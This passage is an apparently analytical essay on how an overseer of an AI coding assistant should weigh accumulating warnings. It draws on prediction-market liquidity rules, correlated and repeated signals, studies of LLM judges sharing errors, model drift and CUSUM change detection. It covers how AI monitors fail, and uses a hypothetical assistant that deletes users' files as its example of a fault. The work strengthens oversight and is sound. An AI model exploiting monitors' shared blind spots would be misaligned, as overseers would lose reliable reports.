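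The square-root rule is volume-adaptive, and at the later stage 100 warnings add only 0.9 to its log-odds instead of 10. Yet it still implies, as the fixed rule does, that the fault almost certainly exists. An overseer can therefore respond less to each signal as signals accumulate and still take the size of the lead into account.

### The impossibility theorem

Abernethy and colleagues also asked how much a market with falling responsiveness has to give up. They considered five properties:

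- Bounded loss: there is a limit to what the market maker can lose.
- No arbitrage: no series of trades guarantees the trader a profit.
- Information incorporation: buying something never makes it cheaper to buy the same thing again.
- Increasing liquidity: as volume grows, the effect of any given trade on later prices shrinks towards zero.
- Shrinking spread: as volume grows, the gap between the buying and selling prices shrinks towards zero.

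They proved that no market with at least two securities can have all five, except trivial markets whose payoffs never vary. The result holds however the market maker uses the history of trades.

The two fault contracts, which together always pay $1, can illustrate the proof. If a market has the last four properties, a contract can never cost more than its maximum payout. If it did, a trader could keep buying it, and information incorporation would keep the price from falling. The spread would eventually become so small that the selling price was also above the maximum payout, and selling at that price would guarantee a profit.

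Next, a trader buys an enormous number of pairs. This isn't a bet either way on the fault, but it raises the volume until the spread is tiny and even a large trade barely affects prices. (For an overseer, this would be a balanced flood.) At least one of the two contracts must now cost less than 75 cents, because otherwise the trader could buy a pair for at most $1 and sell the halves for $1.50. The trader buys M of that contract at close to the current price, and if it pays out, gains at least M/4 dollars. The pairs cost no more than they pay back, so they don't reduce this gain. By buying enough pairs first, the trader can make M as large as they like, so the market maker's loss has no limit.

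*Possibility & Impossibility of Liquidity Adaptation in Prediction Markets* (Frongillo, 2014) sets out which property each known design lacks. Hanson's rule and its relatives lack increasing liquidity. A market maker that never changes its price has every property except bounded loss. Li and Vaughan's buy-only markets lack a shrinking spread. The perspective market lacks information incorporation, as does the design in *Automated Market Makers That Enable New Settings* (Othman and Sandholm, 2012). The spread under the 2010 rule never shrinks below a positive constant, so Othman and Sandholm built their design to charge a per-trade fee that falls towards zero as volume grows.

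### A warning that lowers the alarm

For an overseer, information incorporation means that a warning should never lower its level of alarm. A market can lose this property because its buying price is the midpoint plus part of the spread. A purchase normally raises the midpoint, but it also adds to the volume, which narrows the spread. If the spread narrows enough, the buying price falls. Abernethy and colleagues call a price that falls as people buy "wholly unintuitive and arguably problematic".

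They therefore proposed a weaker requirement, that buying should never lower the midpoint. They proved that the perspective market meets this requirement for a single security, provided that b grows no faster than in proportion to volume and its growth never speeds up. They conjectured, but did not prove, the same result for several securities.

The condition on growth matters because an overseer whose rule breaks it can become less worried after receiving more warnings and no all-clears. All four rules in the table satisfy the condition, although averaging only just does, since another warning leaves the belief unchanged when every signal so far has been a warning. Suppose instead that an overseer worried about floods sets b to V²/1,000, where V is the volume. At 80 warnings and 20 all-clears, b is 10, the log-odds are 6 and the belief is 99.8%. Another 100 warnings raise the lead from 60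 to 160, but they also raise b to 40, so the log-odds fall to 4 and the belief falls to 98.2%.

The theorem doesn't force an overseer into this position. Bounded loss and the ban on arbitrage protect the market maker's money, and an overseer has no money at stake. The theorem also may not apply to a yes-or-no question, which needs only one security. A trader buys that security to bet on the fault and sells it to bet against it. A pair is then a purchase and a sale of the same security, which cancel before the market maker prices anything, so the proof doesn't work. Abernethy and colleagues left open whether a market with a single security can have all five properties.

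That question still appears to be open. Nueve and Waggoner (2025), in *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets*, adapted the volume-parameterised approach to a new way of charging traders. They proved that their version rules out arbitrage but left bounded loss and information incorporation to future work. Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, designed a market maker that blends several cost functions with different levels of liquidity. After each trade, it shifts weight between them based on how far trades are moving the price and how much it stands to lose, rather than on volume. They proved that the blend keeps bounded loss and expressiveness and rules out arbitrage, but they do not list information incorporation among its guarantees.

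The theorem's model also leaves out time, events outside the market and the identity of each trader, as Abernethy and colleagues point out. An overseer often knows when a report arrived and something about who sent it, so it has options that the theorem doesn't cover.

### The argument for adapting

Carried over from markets to overseers, the case for a volume-adaptive rule needs three premises.

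1. Volume measures how much evidence is in.
2. The more evidence is in, the less one more signal should move the belief.
3. What is being judged stays the same while the evidence comes in.

If all three are true, an overseer's responsiveness should fall as volume grows.

The first premise lets the overseer count signals instead of judging what they contain. This has some justification in markets, because each contract costs money. But Abernethy and colleagues' definition of volume requires only that the total never falls and that it grows without limit as trading continues. A trade that expresses no view about the outcome adds as much volume as any other trade of the same size.

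The coin example is meant to support the second premise. For an overseer, that premise must be about log-odds, because changes in probability shrink near certainty even under the fixed rule.

The third premise is needed because old signals can limit how far a new one moves the belief only if they are about the same system. In markets, the thing being judged can change during trading. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) compared Hanson's rule with a Bayesian market maker that learns from trades, in an idealised market. The Bayesian market maker settled on the true value, while Hanson's rule kept fluctuating. But after a sudden change, the Bayesian market maker adapted slowly because it had become overconfident. Nueve and colleagues similarly criticise volume-based rules because their liquidity can only rise, so it can't respond when conditions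 change.

The three premises don't give an overseer a specific rule, because they don't settle how quickly responsiveness should fall. The square-root rule and the averaging rule both satisfy them, but after 6,000 warnings and 4,000 all-clears, an overseer using the square-root rule would be almost certain that the assistant has a fault, while one using the averaging rule would still give it a 12% chance of being fine.

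## Signals that repeat one another

An overseer can receive 6,000 warnings without knowing whether 6,000 people saw the coding assistant delete files or six people saw it and the rest passed the story on. If the signals are independent given the truth, the overseer should add them. If they are all copies of one original, they carry no more information together than the first does alone, and averaging them loses nothing. Most real signals are between these extremes, so how much evidence a given volume provides depends on how much the signals repeat one another.

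### The effective number of signals

The effective number of signals is the number of fully independent signals that would carry as much information as the partly repeated ones the overseer received. To derive it, we can treat each signal as a measurement of the truth plus an error. Suppose that all n errors have the same variance σ², and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is then

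σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of N independent signals would have an error variance of σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

N = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, N approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 10 signals | 100 signals | 10,000 signals | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
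| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When signals have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the second is worth 0.82 of an independent signal, the tenth 0.26 and the hundredth less than 0.01. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources whose errors have a joint distribution, focusing on the normal case. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

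The correlation that matters, ρ, is between the sources' errors, which is different from how often the sources agree. Good sources agree because they are usually right. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times in six must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. An overseer therefore needs past cases in which it eventually learned the truth to measure ρ. It can't work out ρ from the current case alone, because an error shared by every report looks just like a real fault.

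### When repetition justifies a slower rule

The effective number leads directly to an updating rule. Suppose that each signal would be worth 0.1 in log-odds on its own, as under the fixed rule with b = 10. Together, the signals are worth 0.1 times the average signal times the effective number. (This is exact for normally distributed errors and approximate for yes-or-no reports.) An overseer that starts at 50% should therefore divide the lead by

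b = 10 + 10ρ(V − 1),

where V is the volume. If ρ is 0, this is the fixed rule. If ρ is 0.01, b is 9.9 + 0.1V, which is almost exactly the mixed rule b = 10 + 0.1V. So a volume-adaptive rule can be the correct response to repeated evidence, and ρ provides a way to set α, the rate at which b grows. With ρ = 0.1, 60 warnings and 40 all-clears justify a belief of only 55%, and so do 6,000 and 4,000, because the overseer never has more than about ten signals' worth of evidence.

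A small correlation could also explain why 6,000 warnings in 10,000 signals looked 15 standard deviations too high under the fixed rule. A correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times larger, so the excess is only 1.5 standard deviations.

But the ceiling exists only if some source of error affects all the signals, however many arrive. Suppose instead that every incident produces five identical reports and that separate incidents are independent. The effective number of signals is then a fifth of the volume, so it still grows with volume. The overseer should divide each report's weight by five, by using b = 50 instead of b = 10, and keep b fixed. After 6,000 warnings and 4,000 all-clears, the log-odds would be 40, which is still near certainty. Duplicates alone are therefore a reason to give every report less weight, but not to keep lowering that weight as more reports arrive.

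New reports should move an overseer's beliefs less and less only if they increasingly repeat old ones or share a possible mistake with all of them. For example, a popular backup program might move files in a way that makes users think the coding assistant deleted them. Every user of that program could then send an honest report blaming the assistant, and another thousand such reports would not help rule out the mistake. The overseer might settle the question with one check of the assistant's command log.

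A rule based on total volume also does the most harm here. Suppose that 10,000 user reports share a correlation of 0.1, and that the overseer has correctly let b rise to about 10,000. A test then arrives whose errors are independent of the users' errors. If the test is as strong as one user report would be on its own, it should add 0.1 to the log-odds. The rule adds only about 0.0001, because it counts the test as signal number 10,001. The overseer is right to give almost no weight to further user reports, but the rule makes it discount independent evidence just as heavily. An overseer who keeps a separate count for each group of related signals avoids this mistake, though it then has to decide which signals are related.

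### Do numbers count when opinions share a source?

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem, in which a layperson has to choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers whether the layperson should side with the larger group. Two of Goldman's examples suggest not. One is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and the other is a rumour that someone hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically. The argument behind the examples is Bayesian:

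1. When we learn that one person believes a claim, we should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of that belief.
2. When we learn that a second person agrees, we should multiply the odds again. The new ratio compares the chance of agreement if the claim is true with the chance if it is false, given in both cases that the first person believes it.
3. A blind follower agrees with the first person whether or not the claim is true, so both chances are 1 and the ratio is 1.
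4. The follower's agreement therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and so does the agreement of any number of similar followers.

A follower who agrees 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds no evidence if that percentage is the same whether the claim is true or false. To add evidence, the follower must be more likely to agree when the claim is true. For example, a user who tries to reproduce a reported deletion before complaining is more likely to complain if the deletion is real. Reposting someone else's complaint without reading it adds nothing.

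In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects the principle that non-independent opinions never add anything, and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. In Alves and Posselt's reconstruction of the objection, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman treats the relevant probabilities as fixed, when they should change as the layperson learns more. People who repeat a weather forecaster's predictions may know nothing about weather but be good judges of forecasters. If sensible people trust a forecaster because of her record, their trust is evidence that she is reliable.

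Coady is right about this, but Goldman's formula can accommodate it. If we are unsure whether the forecaster is reliable, and followers tend to choose reliable forecasters, then the followers are more likely to agree when the forecast is true. The ratio in the second premise is then above 1, and the followers aren't blind in the sense that the third premise requires. Their agreement can add only a limited amount, though. Suppose a viral complaint is equally likely to come from a careful tester, who is right 90% of the time, or a careless one, who is right half the time. If the overseer started at 50%, the complaint alone would justify a belief of 70%. Endorsements from people who know the tester's work could raise that towards 90%, but even a million of them couldn't raise it further, because they are evidence about the tester and not about the assistant.

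In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady. According to Barnett, and to Alves and Posselt, Lackey separates two ways of depending on someone else's opinion. In autonomous dependence, people assess the source's reliability, watch for reasons to doubt it, and compare what it says with what they already know. Their agreement adds support even if their belief rests entirely on that source. In non-autonomous dependence, people just repeat what the source says. Lackey accepts that their opinions add nothing, but argues that this is because they are irrational and so aren't the source's epistemic peers, meaning people equally well placed to judge the question. On this view, we never need a separate principle that discounts dependent opinions among peers.

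Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people determine a chicken's sex from the way it struts, while one person uses its head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say the chicken is male and the one person says it is female, we should think the two answers about equally likely. The millions would have agreed with one another whether they were right or wrong, so their answers together provide only as much evidence as one person's.

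Thousands of users who have never met can make the same mistake if they all rely on the same misleading error message. I think this is the most useful case for an overseer, because it shows that reports can repeat one another even when the people making them haven't communicated. Checking that each report came from a real, thoughtful person therefore isn't enough to show that the reports are independent.

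Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had. This handles Lackey's cases well. If we don't know whether a student will judge a classmate trustworthy enough to copy, we learn from the copied answer that the student did judge the classmate trustworthy. If we already know the student will, the copied answer adds nothing. When we can't predict the second opinion with certainty, the value of agreement depends on how likely the second person was to catch a mistake. Two independent students who are each right five times in six justify 96% confidence in their answer when they agree, up from 83% for one alone. If the second copies the first but has a 50% chance of catching and correcting any mistake, their agreement justifies 91%.

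However, an opinion can be unpredictable without being valuable. Barnett describes a student who rolls a die, copies a classmate's answer on a one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. The student is usually right and sometimes disagrees, but adds no information to the classmate's answer. An overseer who treated occasional disagreement between two monitors as proof of independence could therefore be badly misled.

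Dependence can make agreement stronger evidence. Suppose two monitors each judge five sessions in six correctly but are never wrong about the same session. Whenever they agree, they are right. This is a good reason to choose monitors for their complementary weaknesses as well as their individual accuracy.

The remaining dispute is about what to assume when we know little about how people formed their opinions. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may treat experts' opinions as independent of one another given the truth. Goldman answered that people in the same field are very often influenced by a common third party. Goldman's default seems much safer for an overseer with many reports. If we assume a correlation of zero, 10,000 signals count as 10,000 independent signals, but if we assume 0.01, they count as only 99.

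### Combining probabilities

Some sources give the overseer a probability instead of a warning or an all-clear. Each source's log-odds are its starting log-odds plus what its evidence added. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that averaging the sources' log-odds gives the belief of someone who saw an average amount of evidence, whereas adding up the evidence from each source uses all of it.

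Suppose three AI judges each start with a 50% belief that there is a fault and end at 80%. If they all relied on the same evidence in the same way, the overseer should average their log-odds and stay at 80%. If their evidence was independent, the overseer should add the log-odds and reach 98%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three judges provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones, so the overseer should multiply the average by 1.5 and reach 89%. This last method is called extremizing because it pushes the average forecast away from the starting belief.

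When an overseer combines judges' beliefs, it should count their shared starting belief only once. Suppose three independent judges each start at a 10% probability of a fault and end at 20%. Each has found evidence for a fault, even though all three still think one is unlikely. Adding their new evidence to the 10% starting belief takes the overseer to 56%. Adding their full log-odds would count the low starting belief three times and take the overseer down to 1.5%.

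Usually the overseer doesn't know how much the judges' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a method that does well in the worst case, assuming that additional experts bring diminishing returns in a particular technical sense. Their results apply to averages of numerical forecasts, not log-odds. If the aggregator knows the starting expectation, it averages the forecasts and multiplies the average's distance from that expectation by a factor that depends on the number of forecasters. The factor approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number grows. For example, if the starting expectation for GDP growth is 3% and a very large group of forecasters predicts 1.5% on average, the method gives about 0.4%.

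So the push outwards levels off as forecasters are added, whereas with independent evidence it would keep growing. It levels off because the aggregator has to guard against both fully correlated and independent signals. Neyman and Roughgarden note that, when signals are normally distributed, the best choice is no push in the first case and a large one in the second. With seven forecasters, their method guarantees at least 31% of the improvement that someone with all the forecasters' information could make on the starting expectation, compared with 25% for plain averaging.

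These guarantees apply to average performance, so the push can still make a particular forecast worse. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that, in its model, a small push outwards is more likely to improve a forecast than worsen it. But the benefit comes from forecasters having different information, which AI judges may lack if they all read the same transcript.

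### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An overseer can ask several language models to judge the same evidence, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested this on 1,189 prediction-market questions whose answers were already known. Three models read the same retrieved sources and decided whether each event had happened. They were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model (identified as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its tables).

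Each model answered about 82% of the questions correctly. A majority vote was correct on 82.9%, but would have been correct on about 91% if the models' errors had been independent. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence reached 83.4%, which beat the best single model by 1.01 percentage points, or 12 questions. Kota gives no significance test for this gain.

Correlations between the models' errors explain most of the shortfall. They were 0.529, 0.580 and 0.689, averaging 0.60. By the formula for the effective number, the three models are worth 1.36 independent ones, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 1.67. Kota's results on unanimous answers fit this well. All three models agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88.3% of them, or log-odds of 2.02. A single model's accuracy corresponds to log-odds of 1.52, so their agreement was worth about 1.34 single answers.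 If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right 99% of the time.

We can also estimate the highest accuracy that voting could reach. Suppose each model's chance of error on a question depends on a normally distributed difficulty that all the models share, plus random variation of its own. If each model is 82% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.60, a vote of three models would be about 83% accurate, close to what Kota observed. A vote of infinitely many such models would be only about 84% accurate.

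Some of the overlap came from the shared evidence. One question was whether Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. None of the ten retrieved sources mentioned that he would, so all three models wrongly answered no. Models that searched for their own evidence might have made more independent mistakes. In other cases, the models had the right evidence but misread it in the same way. Asked whether a budget bill that became law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, they all found figures suggesting a large enough cut, but answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

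Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, and final accuracy was only 76.1%. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed after the models saw one another's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy must therefore have come before the discussion, perhaps because the first-round prompt differed from the one used for independent voting. These figures don't support Kota's explanation that confident but mistaken models persuaded the others. The experiment shows that discussion didn't help, but it gives little evidence of harm.

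*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even greater overlap. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.742 and 0.822, averaging 0.771. At that average, three models are worth 1.18 independent ones, and adding more models could never raise the total above 1.30. The paper describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise", which is much like Barnett's student with the die. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would put the ceiling for a human crowd between about 3 and 10. Error correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, though, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

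The models in these studies are well behind those of late 2026, but better models' mistakes may not be more independent. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so substantially more often when both models were individually accurate, and when they shared a developer or a base architecture. An overseer that replaces its judges with better ones may therefore gain less from a second opinion, even though each judge is more reliable.

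Kim and colleagues note that this matters when one language model judges another's work. A judge from the same developer as the system it checks may share that system's blind spots, and so may any further judges from that developer. The 10,000 positives a week from Anthropic's supervising model may also repeat one another. If the supervisor misclassifies some harmless type of command, it can raise the same false alarm thousands of times.

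Agreement between models still helps decide what people should check. In Kota's study, the models were right on 97.9% of the 563 questions where they agreed with high average confidence, but on only 57.8% of the 211 where they split. However, a different kind of evidence would inform the overseer's belief far more than another similar model. With an average correlation of 0.60, a fourth model would raise the effective number from 1.36 to 1.43, while an equally accurate check with independent errors would raise it to 2.36.

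## Settled beliefs and systems that change

Even if every signal were independent, the case for a volume-adaptive rule would still depend on two other premises: that a signal should move the belief less when more evidence is already in, and that the system stays the same while the evidence comes in.

### Rates and facts

An overseer who asks how often the assistant fails wants a rate, and the natural estimate of a rate is an average. If m is the average of the first n − 1 observations and x is the next one, the new average is

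m + (x − m)/n.

In a running average, the nth observation moves the average 1/n of the way toward that observation. If 60 of 100 sessions have gone wrong, another bad session raises the estimated failure rate by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.004 points if 6,000 of 10,000 have gone wrong.

Whether the assistant has a particular fault is a question of fact, so each independent signal keeps its full weight. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 adds 0.405 to the log-odds, whether it is the second or the ten-thousandth. Signals should count for less as they accumulate when the overseer is estimating a rate, but not when the overseer is deciding a question of fact.

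Many safety decisions depend on whether a rate is above some limit, which is a mixture of the two. Suppose an overseer will withdraw the assistant if more than half of its sessions on a set of very hard tasks fail, and at first treats every failure rate as equally likely. After 60 failures in 100 sessions, the overseer should be about 98% sure that the rate is above the limit, and another failure adds 0.22 to the log-odds. After 6,000 failures in 10,000 sessions, another failure hardly changes the estimated rate, but it still adds 0.18 to the log-odds that the rate is above the limit. The overseer can keep gaining confidence about the decision at an almost constant pace after its estimate has settled, because the margin of error has shrunk as well and a small change in the estimate means more.

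### Balance and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence from the weight of evidence, meaning how much relevant evidence there is in total. Someone who has never seen the assistant work might give a 50% chance that its next session will fail, and so might someone who has watched it fail in 5,000 of 10,000 sessions. The balance is the same for both, but the second observer's evidence has far more weight. If the next session fails, the newcomer's estimate for the one after might reasonably rise to 67%, while the experienced observer's should rise only to 50.005%.

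Brian Skyrms called a probability resilient if learning other things would hardly change it. The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), argued that weightier evidence tends to make probabilities more resilient. Joyce's claim fits the two observers well.

It fits questions of fact less well. Take the coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. After ten heads and ten tails we should think the two possibilities equally likely, and another head should take us to 60% confidence in the heads-heavy one. The first flip would have had exactly the same effect. Twenty flips' worth of evidence has made the belief better informed but no harder to move. (If 10,000 flips split evenly, we should stop trusting the set-up, because either possibility would put the count of heads about 20 standard deviations away from 5,000. A large body of evidence is useful for checking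 assumptions, even when it leaves the belief where it was.)

An overseer can also be close to certain of a well-supported belief and still be right to revise it. A year of clean tests might bring the probability of a fault down to 2%. If the overseer then finds a command log that is 1,000 times more likely with the fault than without it, the probability should rise to 95%, however many tests came before.

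### Systems that change

The assumption that the system stays the same is often false, and the overseer may not know it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" and tracked the probabilities it gave to possible first words. In tests on models they had altered themselves, this method could detect a single step of further training. At six of the ten providers, they found 36 likely changes over about 31 endpoint-years of monitoring, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The method doesn't distinguish a retrained model from new software or hardware, so some of these changes probably had no effect on safety.

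Some AI systems may have changed substantially. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Chauvin and colleagues also mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Grok's developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

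Evidence about a model can go out of date even if the model stays the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users, their prompts and the documents a system retrieves all change after release. An assistant that was safe for writing small scripts may not be safe once people let it manage their servers.

Suppose the coding assistant was sound at first, and the overseer received 4,000 warnings and 6,000 all-clears. An update then introduces the file-deleting fault, and from that day 60% of signals are warnings. Fixed and volume-adaptive rules both divide the lead (warnings minus all-clears) by a positive number, so under any of these rules an overseer who started at 50% returns to 50% when the lead has risen from −2,000 to zero, which takes another 10,000 signals. With a history of only 40 warnings and 60 all-clears, it would have taken 100.

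A fixed rule doesn't by itself protect an overseer from old evidence. It does much better in markets, where the lead stays small because traders stop buying when the price matches their beliefs.

### Market makers after a jump

Brahma and colleagues simulated such a market. Traders arrived one at a time, each with a valuation scattered around a true value, and the true value jumped partway through. The price under Hanson's fixed rule reached the new value quickly but never settled. It adapted much more slowly under the liquidity-sensitive rule of Othman and colleagues, and slowest under the plain Bayesian market maker that learns from trades.

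The Bayesian program stores a best estimate of the value and a standard deviation, σ, that measures its uncertainty. If a trader buys, the trader's valuation must have been above the asking price, so the program raises its estimate and reduces σ. Each step in the estimate is proportional to σ². After a long quiet period, σ is tiny, so each step is tiny too, even if all the new trades are in the same direction. According to *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, if the value then jumps, the time the program takes to recover grows exponentially with the time before the jump.

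The repair lets σ rise again. The program keeps a window of the last few trades, including offers that traders declined, and calculates how probable that sequence is under its current σ and under twice that σ. A mixture of buying and selling is more probable if the estimate is about right and σ is small. A long run of purchases is more probable if σ is large, because the true value could then be far above the estimate. Whenever the sequence is more probable under the doubled σ, the program doubles σ. Five doublings make σ 32 times larger, so a few one-sided trades can undo a long period of growing confidence.

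Brahma and colleagues considered two alternatives. The first, a fixed threshold for "too one-sided", depended heavily on the length of the window. The second, building a constant chance of a jump into the model, would have kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide even in calm periods.

They then compared the repaired program with the fixed rule in 1,000 simulated markets of 200 steps each. The true value, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a 1% chance of jumping at each step. Moderate jumps had a standard deviation of 5, while extreme ones moved the value to any point on the scale with equal probability. They set b so that the gap between buying and selling prices was about the same for both market makers when jumps were moderate.

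| | Repaired Bayesian, moderate jumps | Fixed rule, moderate jumps | Repaired Bayesian, extreme jumps | Fixed rule, extreme jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical price error | 2.92 | 5.38 | 8.78 | 10.79 |
| Average profit | 2,081 | −2,457 | 603 | −1,898 |
| Worst loss | 9,480 | 8,662 | 50,184 | 8,384 |

The repaired program was more accurate with both kinds of jump. When jumps were extreme, however, its advantage was much smaller and its worst loss was six times the fixed rule's. A market maker loses heavily when it stays confident in a wrong price while better-informed people trade against it, and an overseer can make the equivalent mistake.

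In the small human trials, groups of 9 to 17 people watched a ball move randomly over a grid and traded on how often it would reach one edge before the opposite one. The left–right and top–bottom movements followed the same odds, so the same traders could use two comparable markets, one run by each market maker. The Bayesian program made more money in five of the six trials, and its price was closer to the truth in four. In the clearest test of a jump, with nine traders, its typical error in the final minutes was 6.8 points, compared with 16.5 for the fixed rule.

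In the other trials, a few traders had a large effect on the results. About 30,000 of the Bayesian program's 47,000 profit in the first trial came from one trader who was willing to buy at a price of 100. In another trial, trading behaviour misled the program and it lost 10,589, four times as much as the fixed rule. In the second trial with a jump, the traders misunderstood what the contracts would pay, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly either design finds a new value. After the first two trials, the researchers lengthened the window from 5 trades to 10 because the program had been reacting to changes that hadn't happened. In further simulations with more sophisticated computer traders, the program's worst loss was 689,536, while the fixed rule could never lose more than 10,397.

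For an overseer, doubling the uncertainty would be like dividing the number of past signals by four, because the margin of error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Four doublings would turn a history of 10,000 signals into the equivalent of about 40. The overseer would keep its current estimate, but new signals would move it as easily as they did near the beginning.

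### Learning how responsive to be

The 2026 design by Nueve and colleagues also lets liquidity both rise and fall. After every trade, it scores each level of b in its blend on two costs: slippage, the extra amount traders pay because their own trade moves the price, and liability, the most the market maker could lose from its current position. Higher liquidity reduces slippage but increases liability. A standard online learning algorithm, one that updates its choice after each observation, then shifts weight towards the levels with better scores. It always keeps a little weight on every level so that it can switch back.

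In the simulation, one level had b = 1 and the other b = 12. When small trades alternated in direction, the blend moved to high liquidity. When trades kept going in one direction, liquidity dropped sharply and the price became more responsive. Rules based on volume would have become less responsive in both periods.

The guarantee compares the blend's total score with that of the best sequence of levels chosen in hindsight, given a limited number of switches. The excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of trades, so the average excess per trade shrinks slowly towards zero, provided that one level is clearly best outside short adjustment periods. With two levels and three switches, the learning part of the bound allows an average excess of about 16% of the largest possible score after 10,000 trades, and 2% after a million. The mismatch between learning and pricing adds to this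 excess, as do the fees the design charges when weights change.

Nueve and colleagues say that their guarantee covers their mixture of slippage and liability, and they leave its relation to traders' welfare and to the pooling of information for future work. The guarantee does not concern whether the price is right. The price becomes more responsive during one-way trading because the market maker has more to lose. An overseer could instead give the same kind of algorithm a score for forecasting accuracy, but only on questions that are eventually answered.

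Sometimes an overseer knows in advance when the situation will change, for instance because the developer has announced a release. In *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014), Dudík, Frongillo and Wortman Vaughan designed market makers that change liquidity on a known schedule. The parallel is loose, because their aim was to stop paying traders for information that was about to become public. But their design changes liquidity only for the affected part of the market and preserves what traders have revealed about everything else. An overseer could likewise discount old evidence about a component the developer has replaced and keep the rest.

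### How quickly an overseer can notice a change

Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how to detect unannounced changes. In the basic problem, signals follow one distribution until some unknown moment and another afterwards. A detector should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that when the time of the change is unknown but not random, the probability of a false alarm isn't well defined. Researchers therefore use the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed instead.

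The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each signal, the detector adds the log of the likelihood ratio (after the change versus before it) to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. An alarm sounds when the total crosses a threshold. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Gary Lorden developed the first theory of the best worst-case performance for this problem in 1971. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) adds that Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard. When false alarms are rare, its delay is approximately

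delay ≈ ln(average number of signals between false alarms) / (information per signal).

Here the information per signal is the average amount one signal adds to the running total after the change, before any reset. The table applies the formula to signals whose probability of being a warning differs before and after the change.

| Share of warnings, before and after | Information per signal | Delay with one false alarm per 1,000 signals | Per 10,000 | Per million |
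|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5% and 52.5% | 0.005 | 1,380 | 1,840 | 2,760 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.081 | 85 | 114 | 170 |
| 10% and 90% | 1.76 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Cutting false alarms from one in 10,000 signals to one in a million lengthens the delay in detecting a change by only half, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average number of signals between false alarms. The quality of the signals affects the delay far more.

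The middle row describes the assistant whose update introduced a fault. CUSUM would detect the fault after about 114 signals, while the rules based on the lead needed 10,000 just to get back to 50%. CUSUM is faster because its reset prevents all-clears from before the update from accumulating and offsetting later warnings.

CUSUM gives an alarm rather than a probability, but an overseer that tracks a probability can get the same protection. Before each signal, it raises the probability of a fault from p to p + h(1 − p), where h is the chance that a fault has appeared since the last signal. If h is one in 10,000, the probability is always at least 0.01% when the next signal arrives, however many all-clears came before. From there, the same warnings bring it back to 50% in roughly a hundred signals. Every signal still has its full weight in log-odds, but the overseer never becomes so sure the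 system is safe that it needs thousands of signals to change its mind.

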